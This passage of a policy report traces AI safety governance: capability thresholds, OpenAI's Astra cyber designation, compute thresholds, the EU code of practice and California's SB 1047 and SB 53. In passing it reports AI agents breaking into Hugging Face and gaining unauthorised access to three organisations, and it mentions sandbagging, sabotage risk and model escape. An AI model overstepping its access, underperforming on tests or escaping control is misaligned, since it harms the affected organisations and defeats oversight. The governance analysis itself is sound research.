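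Rules on pathogens also influenced other proposals. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold partly by comparison with the class of biological agents that American health authorities consider most dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous AI capabilities, using criteria set by the legislature. Their precedent was the American statute under which officials list dangerous pathogens and toxins.

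A more formal version of the if-then rule comes from finance, aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues describe it as two measurements, one of the danger and one of how well the safeguards work. When the danger reaches a set value, the safeguards must reach a set value too. In principle, a company derives both values from the probability and severity of harm that it is willing to accept. AI companies have mostly skipped this step, and all twelve in the study scored below 25% on stating such a limit. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of it would be acceptable.

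### Which of the nine capabilities became thresholds

Companies have most often set thresholds for three of the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in May 2023: weapons, cyber-offence and AI development. They have tended to make weaker commitments on the rest. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets thresholds for its "tracked" categories but commits the company only to further study and some precautions for its "research" categories.

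| Capability listed in 2023 | Closest category in OpenAI's framework of April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Weapons acquisition | tracked for biological and chemical weapons; research for nuclear and radiological ones |
| Cyber-offence | tracked |
| AI development | tracked, as "AI self-improvement" |
| Self-proliferation | research, as "autonomous replication and adaptation" |
| Long-horizon planning | research, as "long-range autonomy" |
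| Deception | research, as part of "undermining safeguards" |
| Situational awareness | research, through "sandbagging", or performing differently in tests |
| Persuasion and manipulation | removed |
| Political strategy | none |

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible way for it to cause harm. That harm must be severe, beyond what people could have caused with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria favour tracking dangers that arrive as a single event, such as an epidemic or a cyberattack, over those that build up slowly.

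OpenAI moved some capabilities to its research list because it couldn't study them well enough. It moved nuclear weapons there because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and because an attacker would also need nuclear material and specialised equipment. It also moved self-replication, the subject of ARC Evals' first tests, because it considered the threat scenarios immature. If the founding network had controlled the content of company policies, it would probably have kept the self-replication threshold.

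The threshold for AI development, by contrast, became more precise. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into two levels, one for a model that could fully automate entry-level research and one for a model that could dramatically speed up progress. Version 3.0 of its policy described the speedup as two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. Readers found this ambiguous, and in April 2026 Anthropic explained that "progress" meant gains in what AI systems can do rather than in how much researchers produce.

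OpenAI's first framework set thresholds for persuasion. The company removed them in April 2025, arguing that the problem mostly needs society-wide solutions and that the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. It still prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the need for a response from society doesn't excuse the company from making its own.

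He has a good case. Persuasion can be measured, at least in part. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments. OpenAI has a stronger argument when it says that nobody has shown how today's persuasive models would kill thousands of people. But its old Critical threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could surely cause severe harm, whatever the chances of anyone building it.

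In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) returned to part of this subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the European code of practice. The document has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the company's Preparedness Framework.

### Thresholds reached in 2025 and 2026

The first announcements concerned biology. Bengio and colleagues explain that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies called this a precaution and did not claim that the model had definitely reached the capability threshold.

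Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if the model was far enough from the thresholds or if the stronger safeguards were in place. When the company was unsure whether a model was far enough away, it therefore needed the safeguards. Companies that follow such a rule add safeguards earlier than the wording of the threshold suggests, which is sensible because a test that finds no dangerous capability does little to prove that the model lacks it.

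By 2026 it was also hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold for AI development. That February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The company also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

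A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, "likely crossed" the biological threshold, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment. This threshold covers significant help with known weapons for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The notes add that the model could save even experts substantial time.

Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach a Critical threshold. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused all work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and limits on network access. OpenAI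 also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate the model before release.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI cited Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons to strengthen its safeguards throughout training. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI had by then paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

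OpenAI finalized the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It wrote that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra with stronger safeguards.

Events didn't quite follow the framework. OpenAI had promised to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, and it paused the work that fell short of its new requirements rather than all development of Astra. OpenAI could argue that those requirements were the missing safeguards, but it introduced them while developing the model, so outsiders had no earlier standard to judge them by.

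Still, OpenAI gave up computing time and delayed research after a worrying test result, as Shevlane and colleagues had asked companies to do in 2023. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the threshold, because the break-in at Hugging Face a month earlier had already given OpenAI a strong reason to be careful.

### Why lawmakers counted computation instead

A company can revise its threshold when a test turns out to be poor, but legislators have to tell companies in advance whether the law covers them, preferably before they train a model that might be dangerous. Capability tests can't determine this before training, because there is no model to test.

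Developers plan how much computation they will use, for technical and financial reasons. Anderljung and colleagues considered a compute threshold simple and objective, and pointed out that anyone who can afford enough computation to reach it can probably afford to comply with the rules. Models trained with more computation also tend to be more capable. *Legal Considerations* adds that training compute is easier to verify than other measures and hard to manipulate.

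President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, included dangerous capabilities in its general definition of a "dual-use foundation model". But a computation threshold determined which companies had to report to the government until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. The European Union's AI Act also uses a computation threshold, but for a different legal purpose.

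| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | EU AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for general-purpose models | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^25 FLOP |
| Threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations | none |
| Effect of crossing it | duty to report to the government | presumption that the model has "high impact capabilities" |
| Can a model below it be covered? | no | yes, if it has equivalent capabilities or impact |
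| Who could change it | the Commerce Department | the European Commission |

The order is no longer in force, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A common rule of thumb shows how a developer can tell which side of the lines a model is on. Training computation is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

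6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is close to the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024. The result is 3.6 times the European threshold but about a third of the American one. With the same number of parameters, the developer would reach the European threshold at about 4.2 trillion tokens and the American one at about 42 trillion. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

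### Where the two numbers came from

The number used in the American threshold appears in an appendix to the July 2023 paper on frontier AI, where Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a regulator could cover any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". They also suggested exempting models below that figure, to spare small and academic developers. They made no "definite recommendation", and some of them preferred to define frontier AI by whether a developer was trying to advance the state of the art, which would not require first judging how dangerous the model might be.

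The executive order used the same figure less than four months later. The appendix is the most likely source, because the order's definition of a dual-use model also follows the paper's wording closely. The number alone would be weaker evidence, since outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and anyone who wanted a round figure above all existing models could have chosen 10^26. The order's lower threshold for biological models probably came from elsewhere, because the paper excluded narrow systems. RAND also reportedly had a role in the order, which a later section covers.

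California's SB 1047 also used the 10^26 threshold, and its final version added a minimum training cost of $100 million. According to a footnote in the July paper, computation alone for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost "nearly or more than $100 million". Legislators could have obtained that estimate elsewhere, but the bill's use of both figures suggests that an illustration in an appendix had become a standard reference.

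The origin of the European threshold is harder to trace. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no category for such models, and negotiators settled on a threshold late in the talks that ended in December 2023. The Commission then explained that 10^25 FLOP captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, but it didn't say who had proposed the figure. The threshold therefore seems to have been meant to include the leading models of the time, while the American one was high enough to exclude them. The EU and the United States both used training compute but disagreed about whether models already on the market needed attention, which suggests that neither simply copied the other.

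### The dispute over compute thresholds

Anderljung and colleagues themselves identified two weaknesses in a compute threshold. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computation, so a fixed threshold misses more of the dangerous models every year. They suggested lowering it by a formula, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation. The executive order and the AI Act left later adjustments to officials instead. A developer could also release a model just below the threshold and let somebody else train it further. To prevent this, Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal rules on the open release of models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold computation.

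Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research arm and was one of the paper's 24 authors, went much further in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and developers can improve a model in ways that add little to its training computation. She considered the existing thresholds short-sighted and likely to fail, and recommended that any threshold change as the field does and be part of a broader index of risk. She may not have changed her mind, since the 2023 paper states that its authors did not necessarily endorse all of its claims.

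Lennart Heim, who gave feedback on the 2023 paper, and Leonie Koessler had answered much of this in a paper on training compute thresholds, published two months before Hooker's. They accepted that compute is a crude measure of risk but considered it the best available first filter. They thought a threshold should identify models that need a closer look, and evaluations of those models should then determine which safeguards are necessary. Including a harmless model is a minor mistake under this approach, because its developer only has to report or run some tests.

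Their defence is weaker for dangerous models that the filter misses, and Hooker's objection has become stronger on this point. Bengio and colleagues found that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. That computation doesn't count towards either threshold. More initial training still improves models, so the measure keeps some value, but regulators need another way to cover capable models that the filter misses. The AI Act lets the Commission add such models, while the American order had no equivalent for its reporting duty.

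## The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models

The AI Act's compute threshold helps identify which developers have extra duties, and Article 55 states those duties briefly. According to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), a company must assess and reduce systemic risks, evaluate and attack its own model, protect the model and its hardware, and report serious incidents. The details are in a code of practice, which contains most of what the EU took from the AI safety community.

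### From regulating uses to regulating models

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed regulating AI by its intended use, much as the EU regulates machinery or medical devices. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applicants. A model without a particular purpose fell outside these categories.

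The Future of Life Institute, part of the AI safety community, campaigned from 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose systems. France proposed duties for these systems in 2022, while it chaired the Council, where the member states negotiate. The Council adopted a version of the proposal that December. Google and Microsoft wanted the duties to fall on companies that used general-purpose systems for risky purposes. OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

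After ChatGPT's release, the companies also faced opposition from people who usually disagreed with the AI safety community. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and researchers such as Timnit Gebru, known for her work on present-day harms, urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI. In June the European Parliament voted to make developers of foundation models reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The vote came three weeks before Anderljung and colleagues published their paper on frontier AI, so Parliament did not need that paper to decide that models themselves required rules.

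In the autumn, negotiators moved towards stricter duties for only the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy objected in November and argued that foundation models should be subject only to codes of conduct. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, held a similar position. In December 2023, the negotiators agreed to keep binding duties but leave the details to a code of practice.

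### What signatories promise

The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. The first is to write a framework in which the company explains how it assesses risks, which risks it accepts and who is responsible. The company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must explain every revision in a changelog, a requirement that would have exposed the unexplained changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025. It must also check at least once a year whether it has followed the framework.

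Before release, the company identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

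The company also defines risk tiers for the four compulsory risks. It must base the tiers mainly on the model's capabilities, make them measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. It adds a safety margin because tests may miss abilities and safeguards may fail. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must not continue with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk.

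This commitment is firmer than many companies' own policies. Amazon and xAI set no conditions for halting development in their frameworks, yet both signed this chapter. Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own, but it has signed a code that makes no exception for developers whose rivals are ahead. However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and could try to take its competitors into account in them.

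The rules on testing address several of the problems that ARC Evals had when it tested GPT-4. Testers must have enough computing power for long runs and adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Testers must also bring out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and guard against models that deliberately perform badly.

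Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. After release, the company must give other outside evaluators free access. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. None of the twelve company frameworks gave evaluators such protection.

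A company must report a serious incident involving its model within two days if critical infrastructure was disrupted, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

### Borrowing and similarity

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's measures with what companies already do, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the code's rules on identifying risks with company frameworks. Such comparisons show similarity, but they can't show whether the code derives from company practice or the reverse. The wording of the code and of earlier documents is better evidence of where the code's requirements came from.

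| Requirement | Closest earlier practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | RSPs and the Seoul commitments | similarity; the code names no company's policy |
| Compulsory risks | White House commitments of July 2023 | borrowing for most of the list, through a recital of the AI Act |
| Risk tiers | capability thresholds | similarity |
| Model evaluation | ARC Evals' tests and the proposals of Shevlane and colleagues | similarity, though Anderljung worked on both the proposals and the code |
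| Outside evaluators | ARC Evals' access to GPT-4, and disclosure rules in software security | similarity to the first; the code refers to the second |
| Protection against theft | RAND's report on securing model weights | borrowing; the code cites the report |
| Incident reports | EU law on medical devices | borrowing, through another article of the AI Act |

The list of risks has the clearest history. In the White House commitments, companies promised to test for a list of risks, including whether models could "make copies of themselves". The G7 countries reused much of this list in their October 2023 code of conduct. Recital 110 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage without binding force, repeats it almost word for word as a summary of "international approaches". The code of practice cites this recital as a basis for its compulsory risks. Self-replication, which ARC Evals tested for in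 GPT-4, reached the code of practice by this route and appears there under "loss of control".

The glossary also shows RAND's influence. It describes non-state attackers as comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This closely follows RAND's description of one category of attacker, with euros in place of dollars.

The rules on reporting incidents came from the EU's own earlier laws. Three of the four deadlines match those for high-risk systems in Article 73 of the Act, which match deadlines in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. The rules on monitoring a model after release and recalling it also have precedents in product law. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, as simeon_c had wanted RSPs to do, but the EU already used that definition for ordinary products.

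The European chapter has in turn influenced the nonprofits. In August 2025, METR (2025) published a template for company frameworks that it based primarily on that chapter and secondarily on its own comparison of company policies.

### Who wrote it, and who gained

The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including nine for the safety chapter. The chairs were Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. The vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung.

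Anderljung had led the July 2023 paper on frontier AI, and Rajkumar had helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute. Bengio, a leading computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report. Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, was better known for writing about the power of technology companies. People from the AI safety community therefore had a large part in the drafting, but they shared the work with others and worked within a law they hadn't written.

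The code takes the form that *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had recommended. The paper advised governments to begin with high-level principles, supervise companies closely and quickly build up expertise, because safety practices were new and companies knew more about them than officials did. The code relies heavily on terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", which the AI Office must interpret. But EU product law has long set general requirements in legislation and put technical details elsewhere, so the code could have taken this form without Anderljung's involvement.

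About 1,000 stakeholders took part, including companies, academics, civil society groups and representatives of member states. The drafters published versions in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They received 354 written submissions on the first version, according to the European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which gave them an advantage, though the other participants could partly check it because they received the minutes.

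The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late. It lets companies define their own security goal, whereas an older METR template, apparently based on the March draft, set a minimum of the third of RAND's five security levels. This gives companies some freedom, but their goal must still cover attackers like the ten professionals in the glossary. Companies need to publish summaries of their frameworks only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

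They didn't get everything they wanted. Outside evaluation stayed in the code, and the Commission refused requests to delay enforcement of the Act, as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported. The protection for evaluators benefits civil society groups and independent researchers. The rights groups' main defeat was over discrimination.

### The dispute over discrimination

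The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft moved it to a second list of risks that signatories only had to consider.

Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, objected to the code with other negotiators of the law in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, 2025). They accused the drafters of confusing the question of which models count as posing systemic risk with the question of which risks those models actually pose to society. A model's capabilities determine whether it qualifies, but in the negotiators' view, a company whose model qualifies must assess all the systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. They asked Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act, to reject the code if it didn't reflect this.

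The drafters also had a legal argument for leaving out discrimination. The Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. But the same definition mentions fundamental rights, and recital 110 includes harmful bias and discrimination in a list that the drafters otherwise largely followed when choosing the compulsory risks.

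The final code also requires companies to consider risks outside the compulsory four, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. A company then examines whether each risk is specific to highly advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Suppose a model ranks women's job applications below equally good ones from men. The company might argue that older models do the same, conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and not assess it further. It would have to describe this process to the AI Office. It couldn't use the same argument to skip assessing the risk of biological weapons, because that risk is among the compulsory four.

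Cohere and Nvidia cover discrimination in their own frameworks, so this kind of policy can include it. But discrimination fits capability tiers poorly, because a more capable model does not necessarily discriminate more. A regulator that relies more on such tiers is more likely to prioritise dangers that increase with capability, which are the dangers the AI safety community designed the tiers to address.

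This is better evidence of agenda control than anything in the Act's earlier history, because a small appointed group removed an established concern from the compulsory list. But the drafters made the change in a published text, after consultation and with a legal reason, and legislators immediately opposed it. Benifei himself welcomed the finished code, as did Michael McNamara, his co-chair on a parliamentary working group (CADE, *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, 2025).

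The Commission may yet reverse part of the outcome. When it began enforcing the rules, it named "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four compulsory risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The chairs and vice-chairs had urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

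### Signatories

Signing is voluntary and doesn't conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act. But it reduces paperwork and legal uncertainty, according to CSET, so a signature is only weak evidence that a company finds the approach convincing.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Mistral's signature is notable because the company had opposed strict rules for models in 2023 and, by December 2025, still hadn't published the framework it had promised in Seoul.

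xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It complained that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. CSET's own assessment lends some support to his second point, since it found that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Both companies must still comply with the law, but they have to demonstrate by other means that they meet the duties they didn't sign up to.

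### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By then, the EU had postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission began with these rules in 2021, but they will take effect after the rules on advanced models that negotiators added later. Some of the Act's other rules on uses, including its bans, already apply.

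The AI Office was adding 38 people to its staff, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. The chairs had asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. They had also asked for an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, which the Office now has.

On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes one set of requests on safety, security and outside evaluation, and another on copyright and training data. It reports that the second set alone went to more than 30 companies, but Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the first went to about ten companies and the second to 20. She said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese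 companies, and that the Office had also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work. The requests don't establish that anyone broke the law, but incorrect or misleading answers can lead to fines, and the Office can then test a model itself. The Commission is building secure environments for such tests, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The most difficult case concerns two incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the AI Office asked both companies for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

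Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because the models were being tested. Product law usually applies once a company puts a product on the market, and the AI Act excludes earlier research, testing and development, though not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

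That reading would let the Commission act after an escape but give it little power to require precautions beforehand. The code covers a model's whole life cycle, including development before release, and both companies have signed it, but a voluntary code can't extend the law behind it. By making these ideas part of product law, the EU gained the power to fine companies and withdraw models from the market, powers the British and American institutes never had. Its authority is least certain over unreleased models, which can also be dangerous.

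## American state laws from SB 1047 to the Illinois audit requirement

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have regulated unreleased models by placing duties on developers before they began training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but over the next two years California, New York and Illinois enacted weaker laws that require large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk.

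### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023, the same month ARC Evals proposed RSPs. He is almost certainly the state senator mentioned in a footnote to that proposal. He introduced SB 1047 the following February. By June the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. No such model was publicly known at the time.

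The June version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), would have required a developer to write a "safety and security protocol" before training. The protocol would have had to specify tests for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and state when the developer would shut the model down and how it could change the protocol. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or from serious crimes by a model acting on its own, as well as any comparably grave harm. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the model and add safeguards, and it could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

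This list includes all five components of an RSP. The main difference is that a company with an RSP decides how much risk is acceptable, whereas SB 1047 would have set a legal standard. If a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order it shut down or even deleted. A new Frontier Model Division would have accredited auditors and, from 2027, adjusted the compute threshold.

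The Assembly committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, made the bill stricter in some respects. The previous version required developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, which arguably meant only that they had to try not to. The committee banned such releases outright and made independent audits compulsory.

The committee also removed an exemption for developers who certified, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. It did so in response to the California Chamber of Commerce, which pointed out that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Without the exemption, everyone who trained a covered model would have had to assess it.

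In August Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, removed the penalty of perjury and asked developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". These amendments met many of the industry's concerns, according to Fortune (2024), but most of the bill's opponents still opposed it.

### Supporters and opponents

In California, outside organisations can sponsor a bill, which usually means they help draft it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a nonprofit from the AI safety community; Encode Justice, then a youth movement concerned with AI; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

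The table shows how the coalition changed between SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53. It draws mainly on the official lists in the committee's analyses and gives examples rather than every name.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Secure AI Project, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action |
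| AI safety groups in support | Redwood Research, FAR AI, Apart Research, student groups at Harvard and MIT | Redwood Research, Apart Research, Future of Life Institute, AI Futures Project |
| Unions in support | Service Employees International Union (SEIU) California | SEIU California, California Federation of Labor Unions, a council of ironworkers |
| Privacy and children's groups | Oakland Privacy and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, if amended | Oakland Privacy, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction |
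| AI developers | Google, Meta and OpenAI against | Anthropic in support |
| Business groups | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress against | Chamber of Progress against; California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet against unless amended |

By a rough count, AI safety groups made up about a third of the 39 registered supporters of SB 1047 and about a quarter of the more than 50 supporters of SB 53. Some of the other supporters had their own interests in the bills. Both bills provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The University of California and several unions supported SB 53, which placed the cluster at the university if possible and gave labour organisations three of the 14 seats on the body planning it. The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers, had an obvious interest in SB 53's protections for employees.

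The opponents of SB 1047 were also a mixed group. Google, Meta and OpenAI argued that the state should regulate harms from the use of AI rather than the development of models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explained. OpenAI added that weapons proliferation was a matter for the federal government. Advocates of open models feared liability for what other people did with the models. The official list of opponents also includes groups outside the AI industry, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association.

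Researchers were also divided over the bill. Bengio and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton supported it, while their colleague Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. Andrew Ng, who also opposed it, told KQED that it would make startups hire lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks".

Some opponents attacked the founding network by name. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety. It also quoted Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, who dismissed the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things" (EA stands for effective altruism). Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund responded to the broader charge, telling KQED that people could support SB 1047 without believing in scenarios where an AI wakes up and kills everyone.

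Legislators passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that its rules didn't depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

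### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment.

The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025 and listed 23 authors. They included Deborah Raji, known for her work on biased algorithms, and Anka Reuel, a vice-chair for the European code of practice. This was a much broader group than the one that had worked out the idea of an RSP.

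The report recommended that policymakers consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of earlier technology, such as search engines. It compared secrecy about AI risks to the tobacco industry's concealment of its research on cancer, and argued that companies should disclose their own risk assessments. It also recommended independent evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It expressed doubt that any single threshold could identify the models that mattered, and warned against thresholds based on developer size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential models.

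Wiener used these recommendations to develop SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, tests for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and manages risks from its internal use of models. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model.

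A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The July 2023 paper on frontier AI named similar dangers, but also gave disinformation as an example.

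The legislature weakened the bill considerably in its last weeks. To meet opponents' concerns, it removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. It also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, who might include outside testers. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*).

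Some of these changes went against the advice of the governor's experts, who had favoured independent evaluation and opposed thresholds based on a developer's size. The final text had no audits and a larger revenue threshold. The experts gave Newsom grounds for signing a law on frontier models, but late bargaining determined much of what the law required.

Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 shows the direct influence of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on the bill. The company wrote that the bill would formalise practices it and other developers already followed, and gave the RSP as an example. It contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. In a California State Senate press release, Berkeley researcher Jessica Newman also described SB 53 as building on companies' voluntary commitments.

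### New York's version

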